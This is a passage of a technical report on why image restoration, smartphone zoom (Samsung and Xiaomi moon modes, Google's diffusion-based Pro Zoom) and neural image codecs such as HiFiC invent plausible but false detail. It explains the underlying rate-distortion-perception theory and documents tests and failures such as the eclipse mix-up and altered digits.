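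R(D, P) = min I(X; X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

where I(X; X̂), the mutual information, measures how many bits the output carries about the original. Requiring perfect realism raises the curve, so a codec has to accept a larger file or more distortion. For squared error the increase has a limit: R(D, 0) ≤ R(D/2, ∞). In other words, a perfectly realistic codec needs no more bits than an unrestricted codec with half the distortion. When distortion is zero the curves meet, because an exact copy is automatically realistic.

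Suppose one pixel in ten on a page is black, at random, and the file contains no bits, the extreme case of a low rate. A decoder that outputs a blank page gets 10% of the pixels wrong. A decoder that blackens a random tenth of the pixels produces perfectly realistic output but gets 18% wrong.

Blau and Michaeli also trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs on handwritten digits. At 2 bits per digit, only four different files are possible, but the decoders trained for realism used random noise to turn them into clean digits that all differed from one another. Most of these outputs did not show the original digit.

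Compression has one advantage over restoration: an encoder has the original and can choose what to keep, whereas a camera's zoom software has only what the sensor recorded. A codec could in principle use extra bits to preserve digits and faces. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) notes that some exact results for restoration do not carry over to compression.

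More recent theory shows that the error added by requiring realism depends heavily on how "realistic" is defined. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) gives formulas for several definitions. For random numbers that follow a bell curve, stored at one bit each, the lowest squared error without a realism requirement is 25% of their variance. Perfect realism raises this to about 27% if each output number only has to follow the right distribution on its own. The error doubles to 50% if the whole sequence has to follow the right distribution and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

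A codec can reach the doubled squared error with an ordinary encoder designed for accuracy and a decoder that draws from the posterior. The same file can therefore produce a blurry picture or a sharp one, and the sharp one contains no more information about the scene. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) describes a practical version, which adds noise to the decoded picture and then removes it with a generative network. Switching from the most accurate setting to the most realistic one lowers accuracy by 3 decibels, the usual way of stating a doubled squared error.

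*A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) criticises this work for adopting a distance between distributions as a modelling assumption instead of deriving it from first principles. Blau and Michaeli themselves leave open which distance best matches human perception. The criticism is reasonable, and a different measure would change the size of the tradeoff. But the example of the smudged digit doesn't depend on such a measure, because a sharp output has to show either a 6 or an 8 and the data fit both.

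### Uncertainty that a sharp picture conceals

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, study uncertainty instead of distortion. They measure it by entropy power, a measure of how widely the errors spread. For a bell curve, entropy power is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is

N(X|Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / (2πe)

where h(X|Y) is the entropy of the original given the data and d is the number of values in the image. It is zero when the data determine the original. Otherwise, perfect perceptual quality at least doubles the uncertainty. The reason resembles the argument for squared error: the original and the output are again independent picks from the same posterior, and the entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers.

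Cohen and colleagues define quality more strictly than Blau and Michaeli, comparing outputs with possible originals separately for each *y*. In the example with two kinds of smudge, always choosing the likelier digit gave a perfect overall mix, but it fails this test because every smudge of the first kind becomes a 6. The stricter definition therefore rules out this lower-error method and leaves drawing from the posterior as the only way to achieve perfect realism.

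In their experiments with fourfold enlargement and filling in missing regions, they also found no method with both low uncertainty and high perceptual quality. This supports the theorem only indirectly, because entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images and they used an upper bound on the uncertainty instead. They also treat rising uncertainty as rising hallucination, which goes somewhat too far, because a blurred average has errors too but invents no plausible detail. *CHEM* objects on more practical grounds that such measures rate a whole model, while users often need to know which part of an image is at risk.

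Drawing several images from the posterior would expose some of the guesswork. If six of ten reconstructions show a 6 and four show an 8, the digit is in doubt. Many systems return only one image. *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) found that three methods built on generative networks return nearly the same reconstruction every time, with no indication of uncertainty. Rerunning such a method would repeat its mistakes, as happened with one of Kriesel's scanners. The paper's own solver returns varied samples, and an uncertainty map made from them can serve as a check, though a limited one, as the section on testing explains.

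### How training sets the balance

Engineers usually determine whether a network averages or draws through their choice of loss function, the formula that scores its outputs during training.

Squared error measures how far the output is from the original, pixel by pixel. The posterior average minimises it, so a network trained only on squared error gives blurred results wherever the data are ambiguous.

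Learned perceptual similarity compares the two images after passing both through another trained network, and measures the distance between that network's internal features:

Δ(x, x̂) = ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x̂)‖²

The features ψ respond to edges and textures and ignore some exact pixel values, so this loss tends to match human judgements of similarity better. But it is still a distortion measure, so the tradeoff applies to it. When Blau and Michaeli added a term of this kind to their compression experiment, the most accurate outputs looked somewhat better than before, but were still blurrier and less varied than those trained for realism. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) uses their theorem to show that, however good the distortion measure, some data will still produce artefacts unless the compressed file allows exact recovery.

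An adversarial loss rewards realism directly. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell outputs from real images, and the first network gets a worse score when the discriminator succeeds. The discriminator can judge an output without comparing it with its original, so a false but convincing 8 need not count against the first network. Developers therefore usually combine the two kinds of loss:

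total loss = distortion loss + λ × adversarial loss

Codecs add a term for file size. The weight λ determines where a system falls on the tradeoff curve. In the one-pixel example, with the Wasserstein-2 distance as the realism penalty, a λ of 0.98 or more removes all the grey, and a λ of 0.49 gives the half-and-half blend of 0.8 or 0.3. When Blau and Michaeli raised λ from 0 to 0.3 in a network that removed noise from handwritten digits, its outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. People who later use such a system see only the result, so they can't tell which weight its developers chose.

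None of these terms measures meaning. If a swapped digit flips three pixels between black and white on a page of a million pixels, the mean squared error is three millionths. Changing every pixel's brightness by less than 0.2% of the full range would produce the same error, but nobody would notice it. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) note in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that root-mean-square error often misses local details because it averages over the whole image. A network can therefore improve on every reported score during training and still change digits.

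Developers can penalise hallucination more directly. *Hallucination Score* (2025) proposes ways to measure and reduce it in generative super-resolution, but lists a possible loss of sharpness as a drawback, which fits the theory.

### Whether more data or larger models would help

More training data or a larger network would not eliminate these mistakes. Better training brings a network closer to the true posterior, but if that posterior is 0.6 for a 6 and 0.4 for an 8, even a perfect network still has to guess which digit to show.

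Iagaru and colleagues prove a version of this limit that doesn't depend on the network. If two realistic originals both fit the data *y* to within the noise and lie a distance *r* apart, any single output is at least *r*/2 from one of them. In the worst case, a method can do no better than output the midpoint, which for the 6 and the 8 is another grey blur. The limit applies to diffusion models, which are generative networks trained to turn noise into realistic images, and to older methods without trained networks.

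The researchers tested the idea by shrinking images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and training a network to restore them, with every 1, 3 and 4 left out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. With noise, a network of the same design began to hallucinate, and at the higher of two noise levels it turned a 4 into a 9. The most similar pairs of shrunken images differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 on the researchers' scale, while the higher noise level was 0.6, so noise could hide the difference between two digits. The missing 4s may have contributed to that mistake, but the network trained without noise had not seen any 4s either and still restored them.

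The objection is partly right. The noiseless result shows that a good network can recover far more from a small image than a person could see in it. A larger model might also use more context, for example by working out a smudged digit from the total at the bottom of its column. But in both cases the data already contained the deciding information, and where that information is missing, a better model makes the wrong answer look more convincing.

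An image can contain enough data to determine one detail but not another. Iagaru and colleagues edited satellite images with 2.5-metre pixels and checked which changes would still show at 10 metres. Removing a group of houses left a clear trace in the coarse image, so a method that stays faithful to the data has to show something there. Changing buildings from good condition to bad left almost no trace, and no network could tell the two conditions apart from the coarse image alone.

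## Phone cameras that add detail the sensor did not record

The coarse satellite images could not show whether a building was in good condition. Phone cameras run into the same kind of limit when they photograph the moon, because their lenses are so small. A lens with an opening of width D blurs together any two points separated by less than the angle

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and θ is in radians. For green light and an opening of 5 millimetres, about what a phone's long lens has, the angle is 0.00013 radians. At the moon's distance this comes to about 50 kilometres, and most lunar craters are smaller than that. Taking more frames doesn't help, because the lens blurs the light before it reaches the sensor.

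Some phones take crisp pictures of the moon. Huawei's P30 Pro had a Moon Mode in 2019, and critics in China soon accused the company of adding features that the camera had not recorded, which Huawei denied. Samsung's Galaxy S20 Ultra introduced a 100x "Space Zoom" in 2020. The photography site PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* describes the first version as little more than a digital crop that smeared the pixels together. A year later Samsung's phones could recognise the moon, and the pictures improved a great deal.

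### Recognising the moon, then enhancing it

Samsung describes the process on a support page that it updated in April 2024. The function is called Scene Optimiser, and it has handled the moon since the Galaxy S21 series:

1. A network trained on pictures of the moon, from full to crescent, finds the area of the frame that the moon occupies.
2. The camera lowers the brightness so that the moon shows clearly. This also darkens the sky, so an early-evening photograph shows a darker sky than the real one.
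3. Once the moon has been in focus for more than 1.5 seconds, image stabilisation locks onto it.
4. When the user presses the button, Scene Optimiser decides whether to apply its "detail enhancement engine".
5. The camera takes more than ten frames and merges them into one bright picture with less noise.
6. The enhancement engine, a second trained network, removes the remaining noise and enhances the details further.

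Only the last step can add detail to the moon that the camera did not record. If clouds cover the moon, the first network doesn't recognise it and the enhancement doesn't run.

Merging frames probably contributes less here than Samsung's account suggests. Commenters on the technology site Hackaday pointed out that the moon is sunlit and about as reflective as dusty asphalt, so a camera that can photograph a street in daylight already gets enough light from it. A moon photograph lacks sharpness, which leaves much of the improvement to the second network. "Enhancing" could mean strengthening a crater that the sensor recorded faintly, or adding one that it didn't record at all.

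### Three tests with a moon on a screen

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested whether Space Zoom added detail to pictures of the moon. The user shrank a photograph of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it until almost no detail remained, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room and photographed the screen with Space Zoom. The phone's picture had surface detail that the picture on the monitor lacked.

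The moon is about 3,475 kilometres wide, so each pixel of the shrunken image covered at least 20 kilometres. A pattern needs at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so the shrinking removed all detail finer than about 40 kilometres. The blur then removed most of the remaining detail. A camera pointed at a monitor cannot record more of the moon than the monitor displays, so the new detail could not have come from the lens, the sensor or the merging of frames.

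One Hackaday commenter objected that blurring does not remove information, and that the phone might have reversed the blur by deconvolution. This method works out how much a blur weakened each pattern in the image and amplifies the pattern by the same factor. A heavy blur can leave almost nothing to amplify. If it reduces a pattern from 40 brightness levels to 0.04, for example, rounding removes nearly all of the pattern because the image file stores only whole levels. Another commenter answered more simply that ibreakphotos had reduced the resolution before blurring, and that the phone's picture had more resolution than its source.

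A further test makes deconvolution an even less likely explanation. The user put one plain grey square on the moon and another in the sky beside it. The phone added texture to the square on the moon but not to the one in the sky. A uniform square contains no detail to recover. If the monitor's pixel grid or ordinary sharpening had caused the texture, both squares should have shown it. The software must therefore have added lunar texture based on the square's surroundings.

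The third test used a picture of a whole moon next to a cropped one. The phone added detail only to the whole moon. Both moons went through the same lens, exposure and merging, so these cannot explain the difference. Most likely, the first network recognised only the whole moon, and the second network ran only where the first had found a moon. Samsung describes the same two stages.

These tests are well designed, but they come from one anonymous user. Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* describes an attempt to repeat the first test with the same blurred image. Reviewer Sean Riley and more than half a dozen colleagues all failed, and their best result was only slightly less blurry than the source. Riley suggested that the phone's software version, the room's lighting, the amount of blur or the monitor might have differed, and he did not accuse the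 Reddit user of lying.

The failure is evidence against the claim that any blurred moon will trigger the effect. It is weaker evidence about what the second network does, because that network runs only after the first one recognises a moon. If a slightly brighter room prevented recognition, the moon would have stayed blurred whatever the second network had learned. The magazine Input had made a similar mistake in 2021, when it photographed a crescent-shaped piece of garlic, found no lunar texture in the image, and treated this as evidence in Samsung's favour.

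A Hackaday commenter wrote that a few people had reported reproducing the Reddit result. Samsung's support page also makes the result more credible, because the company writes there that it is working to reduce "potential confusion" between the real moon and an image of the moon. It would not need to do this if its phones never confused the two.

### Samsung's denial and the moon's unchanging face

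On 14 March 2023 Samsung told PetaPixel that its software recognises the moon, takes several shots and then uses AI to enhance the details, but "does not apply any image overlaying to the photo". The denial may well be true, because a stock photograph pasted over the moon would have looked the same after ibreakphotos turned the brightest parts of the test image plain white. The phone's output changed, as one of the sceptics on Hackaday noted.

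But the denial concerns how the detail was added, while the complaint was about where it came from. A network trained on pairs of poor and good moon pictures adjusts its weights until it can turn the poor ones into good ones. The weights then encode the moon's usual markings, even though no picture file is stored. One Hackaday commenter compared this with wrapping a moon texture around a digital sphere, turning it to match the photograph and blending it in. The blending would differ from picture to picture, but the craters would still not come from the sensor.

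In Input's 2021 investigation, Samsung's phone took a sharper moon picture than a Sony camera with a 600-millimetre lens. Input concluded that Samsung wasn't faking its pictures, but several Hackaday commenters thought the comparison proved that it was. The comparison isn't decisive, because haze or poor focus can spoil a long-lens photograph, but it does fit the calculation at the start of this section.

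A better defence is that the added detail is correct. The moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, and its surface barely changes. A blurred photograph of most subjects could match many different originals, but once the software has identified the moon, only one set of craters is plausible. The owner therefore gets a nice picture with the craters more or less in the right places. The recorded data are needed mainly for the moon's phase and tilt, and one commenter remarked that a calendar and a satellite position could supply those.

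This is a reasonable defence of the picture as a souvenir, but a weaker defence of it as a record of what was in front of the lens, because the grey square was there too and the phone covered it with lunar texture. Another Hackaday commenter wondered what would happen if the International Space Station crossed the moon as the photograph was taken. The defence also assumes that the first network never mistakes something else for the moon.

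### The solar eclipse of August 2026

During the solar eclipse over parts of Europe on 12 August 2026, the French technology site Frandroid compared four expensive phones using the same solar filter and procedure: the Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, the Google Pixel 10 Pro XL and the Xiaomi 17 Ultra. Creative Bloq's *This smartphone's solar eclipse fail shows the problem with AI-enhanced photography* reports that the Xiaomi phone's Supermoon mode turned on automatically as the moon began to cover the sun. The mode added a lunar surface to the sun, so the result looked like one moon passing in front of another.

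Other owners of Xiaomi phones posted similar pictures. "The moon was the other one," a Spanish user wrote. Another found that the false surface disappeared after they switched off Supermoon mode.

The eclipse was a good, though unplanned, test of moon modes. The bright object was known to be the sun, which has no craters. The other three phones photographed it through the same filter without adding a lunar surface, so the texture did not come from the filter or the sky. The user who switched the mode off provided a second comparison, on a single phone.

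A phone can mistake a partly eclipsed sun for the moon. Through a solar filter, the sun appears as a bright shape on a black background. It looks about the same size as the moon from Earth, and it becomes a crescent when partly covered. Nearly all the similar shapes that people photograph with a phone's zoom are the moon. Suppose that out of a million such photographs, 999,900 show the moon and 100 show an eclipsed sun. A network that labels them all as the moon is right 99.99% of the time, so it would look almost perfect in a test on ordinary photographs. During an eclipse, however, it would mislabel every photograph of the sun.

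Checking the date alone could have prevented the error, because a solar eclipse happens only at new moon, when the moon's sunlit side faces away from the Earth and there is no bright moon to photograph.

The eclipse is therefore a counterexample to the defence that the moon always shows the same face. That defence covers only the second network, and the user depends on both. Knowledge of the lunar surface makes a picture more accurate only if the object is the moon. If it isn't, the same knowledge produces a detailed but completely false picture, however accurate the craters are.

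Samsung's phone was among the better performers in the comparison. This shows that its software didn't mistake the sun for the moon that day, but it is little evidence of what the software adds to photos of the moon.

Xiaomi's error was also unusually easy to spot because viewers knew which of the two bodies was the sun. In an ordinary moon picture, the added surface would have looked as the user expected. PetaPixel had noted in 2023 that Xiaomi and Vivo had offered Supermoon modes for at least two or three years.

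PetaPixel also thought at the time that this kind of enhancement worked on no other subject, though the same article describes a possible exception. In a Reddit user's photograph of a distant building, apparently taken with Space Zoom, shapes resembling Korean or Chinese characters had replaced many of the windows. The characters were meaningless, and a daylight picture of the same building had fewer of them. A network trained to sharpen print may have rendered rows of dark windows as writing, but it isn't clear which functions were switched on.

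### Getting more detail from a shaking hand

Google's Pixel phones first extended their zoom differently, with Super Res Zoom. It uses the burst method described earlier, in which hand tremor shifts the picture by a fraction of a pixel between frames. Delbracio and colleagues attribute the tremor partly to mechanical reflexes and partly to tiny muscle contractions.

The benefit is easiest to see in a single row of pixels. Suppose a thin dark line crosses a bright wall. The line is half a pixel wide, so the table divides the scene into cells of that width, with a brightness of 40 for the line and 200 for the wall:

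| | Line in the third cell | Line in the fourth cell |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 200, 200, 40, 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200, 40, 200, 200 |
| First frame (cells 1–2, 3–4, 5–6) | 200, 120, 200 | 200, 120, 200 |
| Second frame, half a pixel over (cells 2–3, 4–5) | 120, 200 | 200, 120 |

The first frame is the same in both cases, so software with only this frame would have to guess which is correct. The second frame provides a measurement that distinguishes them. A burst gives the software many shifted frames, and it can work out each shift by aligning them.

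Google now sells the method as Super Zoom, for magnifications up to 30x. With a 5x lens, 30x requires a sixfold enlargement, but merging frames shifted by hand shake provides only about twofold. Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom* (2025) slightly overstates the case when it describes Google's earlier processing as inventing nothing, because enlarging any single frame relies on assumptions about what images look like. But the software had measurements to work from, and where it lacked them the picture usually just looked poor.

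### Rebuilding the picture with a diffusion model

The Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, extended the zoom to 100x with a feature that Google first called Pro Res Zoom and later Pro Zoom. At 100x, the phone enlarges the image from its 5x lens twentyfold in each direction, so the picture comes from 1/400 of the sensor's area. Merging frames can at best quadruple the number of real samples in that area. To produce a picture with as many pixels as the whole sensor, the software would still have to make about a hundred pixels from each sample.

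Google uses a diffusion model for this step. Developers train this kind of model by adding more and more noise to photographs and teaching it to reverse the process. An image generator starts from pure noise, but an upscaler starts from a poor photograph and treats its blur and grain as damage to remove.

Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* specifies a single-step model that runs on the phone itself. Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera, told the journalist Allison Johnson that it is also a latent model, meaning that it works on a compressed version of the image. Johnson (2025), in *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, reports that an early version took about a minute per picture and that Reynolds's team reduced this to four or five seconds. Together with the usual design of latent diffusion models, these accounts suggest the following sequence:

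1. The camera takes the picture and crops it to the distant area.
2. If the software detects a person, it excludes that part of the picture from the next steps.
3. An encoder turns the crop into a much smaller grid of numbers.
4. The diffusion model changes these numbers, in one pass, into numbers typical of a sharp photograph. The crop conditions the result, so the main shapes and colours should stay in place.
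5. A decoder turns the numbers back into a full-size picture, and the phone saves it next to the unprocessed one.

Google says openly that in the fourth step the model keeps the few shapes and colours that the sensor recorded and "fills in the rest of the missing information". Google also says the model can "extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture", which is close to this report's definition of hallucination.

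The more detail the crop contains, the more closely it constrains the result. In a bright scene at 35x, the outline of a window or a branch leaves few plausible ways to fill in the rest. At 100x in poor light, very different scenes can produce the same smudge, and Android Authority warns that the model may then reinvent whole objects.

Google also recommends the zoom for landscapes and landmarks but suggests keeping wildlife to about 30x to 60x, probably because fur is harder to imitate convincingly than stone.

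People are the only subject that Google's software leaves unchanged while it enhances everything around them. To illustrate why, Android Authority used a diffusion upscaler to enlarge a coarse, computer-generated picture of a person threefold. Eight runs with identical settings produced eight slightly different people, whose eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and facial structure all varied. A phone owner who saw only one of these results would have no reason to suspect that the others were possible. The upscaler wasn't Google's own model, but the test shows how the random draw described in the previous section can change a face, even at a much smaller enlargement than 100x.

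### Failures with print, an aircraft and a window

Google has announced no similar exclusion for printed text, though it carries as much meaning as a face. Within a day of the launch, a Reddit user photographed a shelf of video games in a shop with a Pixel 10 Pro XL. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) found the 30x picture partly successful, because the figure of Mario was cleaner but the fine print was poor. At 100x, the artwork became sharp-edged blobs without faces, and the lettering no longer resembled the English alphabet. According to PhoneArena, the user complained that the new text had no connection with the original.

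The design of latent models may contribute to this. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, each cell of the compressed grid represents a square of 8 by 8 pixels, which could contain a whole small letter. But the main difficulty, as with the 6 and the 8, is that different letters leave nearly the same smudge. Small errors in the bricks of a wall matter less because the result still shows a wall.

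Android Authority also discusses a photo of a passenger jet that the technology site CNET took at 100x zoom. In the photo, the jet had extremely thin wings, a right engine that wasn't attached to its wing, and a nose that seemed to have been stuck on afterwards. CNET's 30x photo of a city looked fine.

The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, raised the zoom limit to 120x using the same method. Google's *How Pixel's AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains that beyond 30x the phone takes a burst of photos, which a generative model uses to make a new version of the distant scene with "new, detail-rich pixels". PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) judges the results usable for social media, but reports that the phone still replaces writing with nonsense shapes when the source is too small to read.

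The most informative test is in Bhutani's *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous* (2026), based on a week with the phone. From across a large park, the zoom made the sign on a stone building readable when Bhutani could barely make it out himself. At a 500-year-old step well, it brought out the grooves of a floral carving. In dim light, it turned the print on a can across the room into gibberish, and it rendered a distant road sign no better.

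Bhutani also noticed a faint pattern in the window panes of the stone building. When he looked at the doorway more closely, the panes had no such pattern.

The window panes are a more serious failure than the can, even though the picture of the can looks much worse. Anyone can see that gibberish is not the real print and will disregard it. A patterned window pane is ordinary, so a viewer has no reason to doubt it, and Bhutani could rule out the pattern only by checking the real pane. Collections of amusing failures give a poor idea of how often such phones change a scene, because they contain the errors that people can recognise from the picture alone.

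This is hard even with a subject as well known as the moon. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared moon photos from a Pixel 10 Pro XL and a telescope costing more than $2,000. The phone's craters looked convincing, but some were wrong. The model had evidently learned what craters look like better than where they are. The argument that added detail is safe because the moon never changes therefore fails for a general model, even when the object really is the moon.

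Other manufacturers use similar methods. Oppo's AI Telescope Zoom, on the Find X8 series and the OnePlus 13, fills in missing detail at long range.

### Is it "just a different algorithm"?

Reynolds told Johnson, "Generative AI is just a different algorithm with different artifacts." He said phone cameras have long used algorithms to identify subjects and improve detail, and engineers have always had to remove the unwanted side effects.

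Every digital camera fills in colours that its pixels did not record. The moon modes suggest that older networks that are not diffusion models can also add false detail, and the Xerox scanners changed digits without any trained network. A rule that accepted every picture made without generative AI and rejected the rest would therefore get many cases wrong.

But the kind of artefact matters, because the blur, grain and jagged edges left by an ordinary digital zoom show the viewer that the camera recorded very little. A diffusion model removes these and may leave a patterned window in their place. Reynolds praised such models as "pretty good at killing the artifacts". If he means the visible ones, this is also the drawback, because the model removes the signs of missing information without recovering it.

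Zooming to 100x also involves more guesswork than filling in a pixel's missing colours. The camera estimates those colours from measurements taken a pixel or so away, but at 100x each real sample has to account for around a hundred pixels of the finished picture, which leaves enough room for the software to invent an entire word.

Google's precautions are also hard to reconcile with the word "just". Google does not apply the process to people, keeps the unprocessed picture and labels the new one "edited with AI tools". Reynolds could fairly answer that careful engineers take precautions with any algorithm, but excluding people implies that Google thinks this algorithm's mistakes can change who someone appears to be. Changes to a number plate or street sign can matter as much.

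Reynolds also argued that the feature is "tuned very carefully to just be a picture" and does nothing that people wouldn't expect from a camera. Six Colors' *When your camera's zoom is an AI illustration* (2025) quotes the novelist John Scalzi, who objected that the phone makes up details "that seem reasonable to assume are there" instead of bringing out real ones. Simons (2026), in *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?*, calls the result effectively a generated picture based on a real scene. Reynolds's description is closer to the truth for a well-lit landmark at 40x, while Scalzi's is closer for small print at 100x.

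### What users know and what they can switch off

Whether people expect this from a camera depends partly on what the manufacturer tells them, and Google has described the feature in several ways. In its launch announcement, *Powerful and proactive*, Google promised that a generative model would "recover and refine" intricate details. "Recover" implies that the details were already in the recording. The later technical post used the more accurate "extrapolate". In its online shop, Google went further and told buyers that the feature was no longer just about enhancing photos but about "intelligently creating them".

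Many owners seem not to realize that their phones add detail to pictures. After a partial lunar eclipse in late August 2026, people with new Pixel 11 Pro phones posted sharp pictures of the moon and praised the camera. Kellen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature*, reports that many of them believed the camera had captured what they saw, until other users began to mock them. One user posted an eclipse picture from a Pixel 10 Pro with and without the AI processing, and the two versions looked very different. These are impressions from one online forum, so they don't show what share of owners misunderstood the feature. But people who join a forum about Pixel phones probably know more about them than most buyers do.

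All three manufacturers offer some way to avoid the added detail:

| Feature | When it acts | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's Scene Optimiser | when it recognises the moon | switch off Scene Optimiser in the camera settings |
| Xiaomi's Supermoon mode | automatically on the 17 Ultra | switch off the mode in the settings |
| Google's Pro Zoom | beyond 30x | stay within 30x, or use the unprocessed copy |

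Users have to know about the enhancement before they would look for the switch, and little in the moon modes indicates it. Samsung's switch controls a general scene-recognition function, so its name doesn't indicate that it affects crater detail. Riley recommends Samsung's separate Expert Raw app to anyone who wants pictures without embellishment.

Xiaomi's mode seems to have become harder to notice over time. In 2023 PetaPixel described Supermoon as a mode separate from the main camera's zoom, and anyone who opened a mode with that name was asking for a special picture of the moon. On the 17 Ultra the mode started by itself, even when people pointed the phone at the sun, which turned a requested effect into hidden content alteration.

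Google's approach is better for photographers because they can compare the two saved pictures and see what the model added. droid.tools reports that the Pixel 11 Pro still keeps both. But the unprocessed picture may be too poor to confirm or rule out a detail. If it shows a grey smudge where the processed picture shows a patterned window, the photographer can tell that the unprocessed picture doesn't support the pattern, but not what the window looks like.

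Someone who is sent a photograph usually gets only the processed version. The label is in the file's metadata, where few people look, and Johnson notes that a screenshot removes it.

Demand for such pictures is divided. In a reader poll in Simons's article, 41% of 115 votes went to Pro Zoom as the Pro feature most wanted on the cheaper Pixel 11, more than to any other feature. Reynolds said in an interview with The Verge, quoted by Gruber (2026), that a growing number of people want photographs that feel "more authentic or traditional, by their definition". Google responded on the Pixel 11 with Camera Looks, a set of options for how the camera captures and styles a picture, but choosing a style does not show which details the sensor recorded.

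## Neural image compression and changed meaning

A phone owner can switch off zoom enhancement or keep the unprocessed copy, but compression is harder to avoid because nearly every photograph is compressed and hardly anyone chooses the codec.

*A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) includes an example of a neural codec, which contains trained networks, changing a number in an image. The codec reduced the file from 4.1 megabytes to 159 kilobytes and changed a line of small digits from 2264-7668 to 2254-7664. The digits were still crisp, and Google's text recognition software read the same wrong number. JPEG compression to almost exactly the same file size made the digits hard to read, so few people would have relied on them.

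Both small files took up 0.46 bits per pixel (the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels). An ordinary colour image takes up 24 before compression.

### From pixels to a file and back

A neural codec has the same main stages as JPEG, but trained networks replace much of the fixed arithmetic:

| Stage | JPEG | Typical neural codec |
|---|---|---|
| Transform | 64 fixed wave patterns for each block of 8 by 8 pixels | a trained encoder network |
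| Quantisation | division by a table, then rounding | rounding, at a scale set by training |
| Entropy coding | run lengths and Huffman codes | arithmetic coding, guided by a hyperprior |
| Reconstruction | the same wave patterns, added together | a trained decoder network |

The encoder network first turns the picture into a coarse grid of numbers, called the latent representation. Training determines what these numbers stand for. In HiFiC, the codec that changed the digits, each grid position covers 16 by 16 pixels. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues introduced it in *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression* (2020). HiFiC's smallest setting aims for 0.14 bits per pixel, or about 36 bits for a 16-by-16 square that takes up 6,144 bits uncompressed. Busy areas get more bits than average and flat areas fewer, but a digit 16 pixels tall may still have to fit into a few dozen bits.

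Both kinds of codec then round their numbers. JPEG first divides them by values from a table stored in the file, so anyone can change the quality by scaling the table. In a neural codec, the encoder network sets the size of each number, and numbers it makes small enough round to zero. Developers can't easily adjust these sizes afterwards, because they don't know exactly what each number contributes to the picture. Hofer notes that they therefore usually train a separate model for each quality level.

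Rounding also interferes with training, because a small change in the encoder usually leaves the rounded numbers the same, so the training algorithm gets no information about how to improve the encoder. In *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior*, Ballé, Minnen and colleagues (2018) add random noise between −½ and ½ during training instead, and round only when the codec is in use.

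Entropy coding, the third stage, loses nothing. It gives short codes to likely numbers and long codes to unlikely ones, so that a number with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits. The codec therefore needs good estimates of the probabilities, which differ between a patch of sky and a tree. The hyperprior of Ballé and colleagues provides these estimates with a second pair of networks:

1. The first of them summarises how widely the latent numbers vary in each part of the picture.
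2. The codec rounds this summary and stores it in the file as side information.
3. The second network turns the summary into an expected spread, σ, for every latent number.
4. The arithmetic coder uses these spreads to assign codes. The decoder reads the summary first, calculates the same spreads and recovers the latent numbers exactly.

If the numbers follow a bell curve around zero, as Ballé and colleagues assume, the costs look like this:

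| Number to store | Expected spread 0.5 | Expected spread 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 4 | 39.5 bits | 4.0 bits |

In a plain area with a small expected spread, each zero takes about half a bit to store, but an unexpected 4 takes almost 40. The codec can signal a larger spread for that spot, but this also takes bits. A small, isolated detail, such as a person on a distant lawn, therefore takes many bits to store. Training penalises every bit, so the encoder may learn to leave such details out.

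The last stage determines what appears in the gap. In JPEG, missing wave patterns leave blur or visible blocks. A neural decoder has learned which pixels usually go with which latent numbers, so it can fill the gap with something that looks normal.

Most recent neural codecs keep the hyperprior and differ mainly in the decoder. HiFiC uses a generative network trained against a discriminator, and CDC uses a diffusion model. JPEG AI, the first international image coding standard based on end-to-end training, uses a network with attention, which helps it relate distant parts of a picture.

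### The part of the training loss that permits invention

Mentzer and colleagues train HiFiC's encoder, decoder and probability model together on a single loss:

loss = average of [λ·r(y) + k_M·MSE(x, x′) + k_P·LPIPS(x, x′) − β·log D(x′, y)]

Here x is the original, y the stored latent numbers and x′ the decoded picture. The four terms have different jobs:

- **λ·r(y)** is the cost of the file in bits. Whenever a file exceeds the target size, λ switches to a much higher value, which keeps the average close to the target.
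- **k_M·MSE(x, x′)** is the squared error between the original and the output.
- **k_P·LPIPS(x, x′)** is a distance based on learned perceptual similarity.
- **−β·log D(x′, y)** is the adversarial term. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a real image.

The adversarial loss allows the system to invent detail, as it does in other systems that use one. Suppose the stored numbers fit both a 6 and an 8. If the discriminator gives a grey smudge a 5% chance of being real, the penalty is 3.0β. If it gives a sharp 8 a 50% chance, the penalty is only 0.69β, even if the original digit was a 6. The squared error and the perceptual distance penalise a wrong digit, but they also penalise the smudge.

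The discriminator receives the stored numbers, so it can learn to reject an output that contradicts them. In HiFiC, this means the decoder can invent detail mainly where the file doesn't determine the picture. The first term also matters, because a smaller target size leaves more of the picture undetermined.

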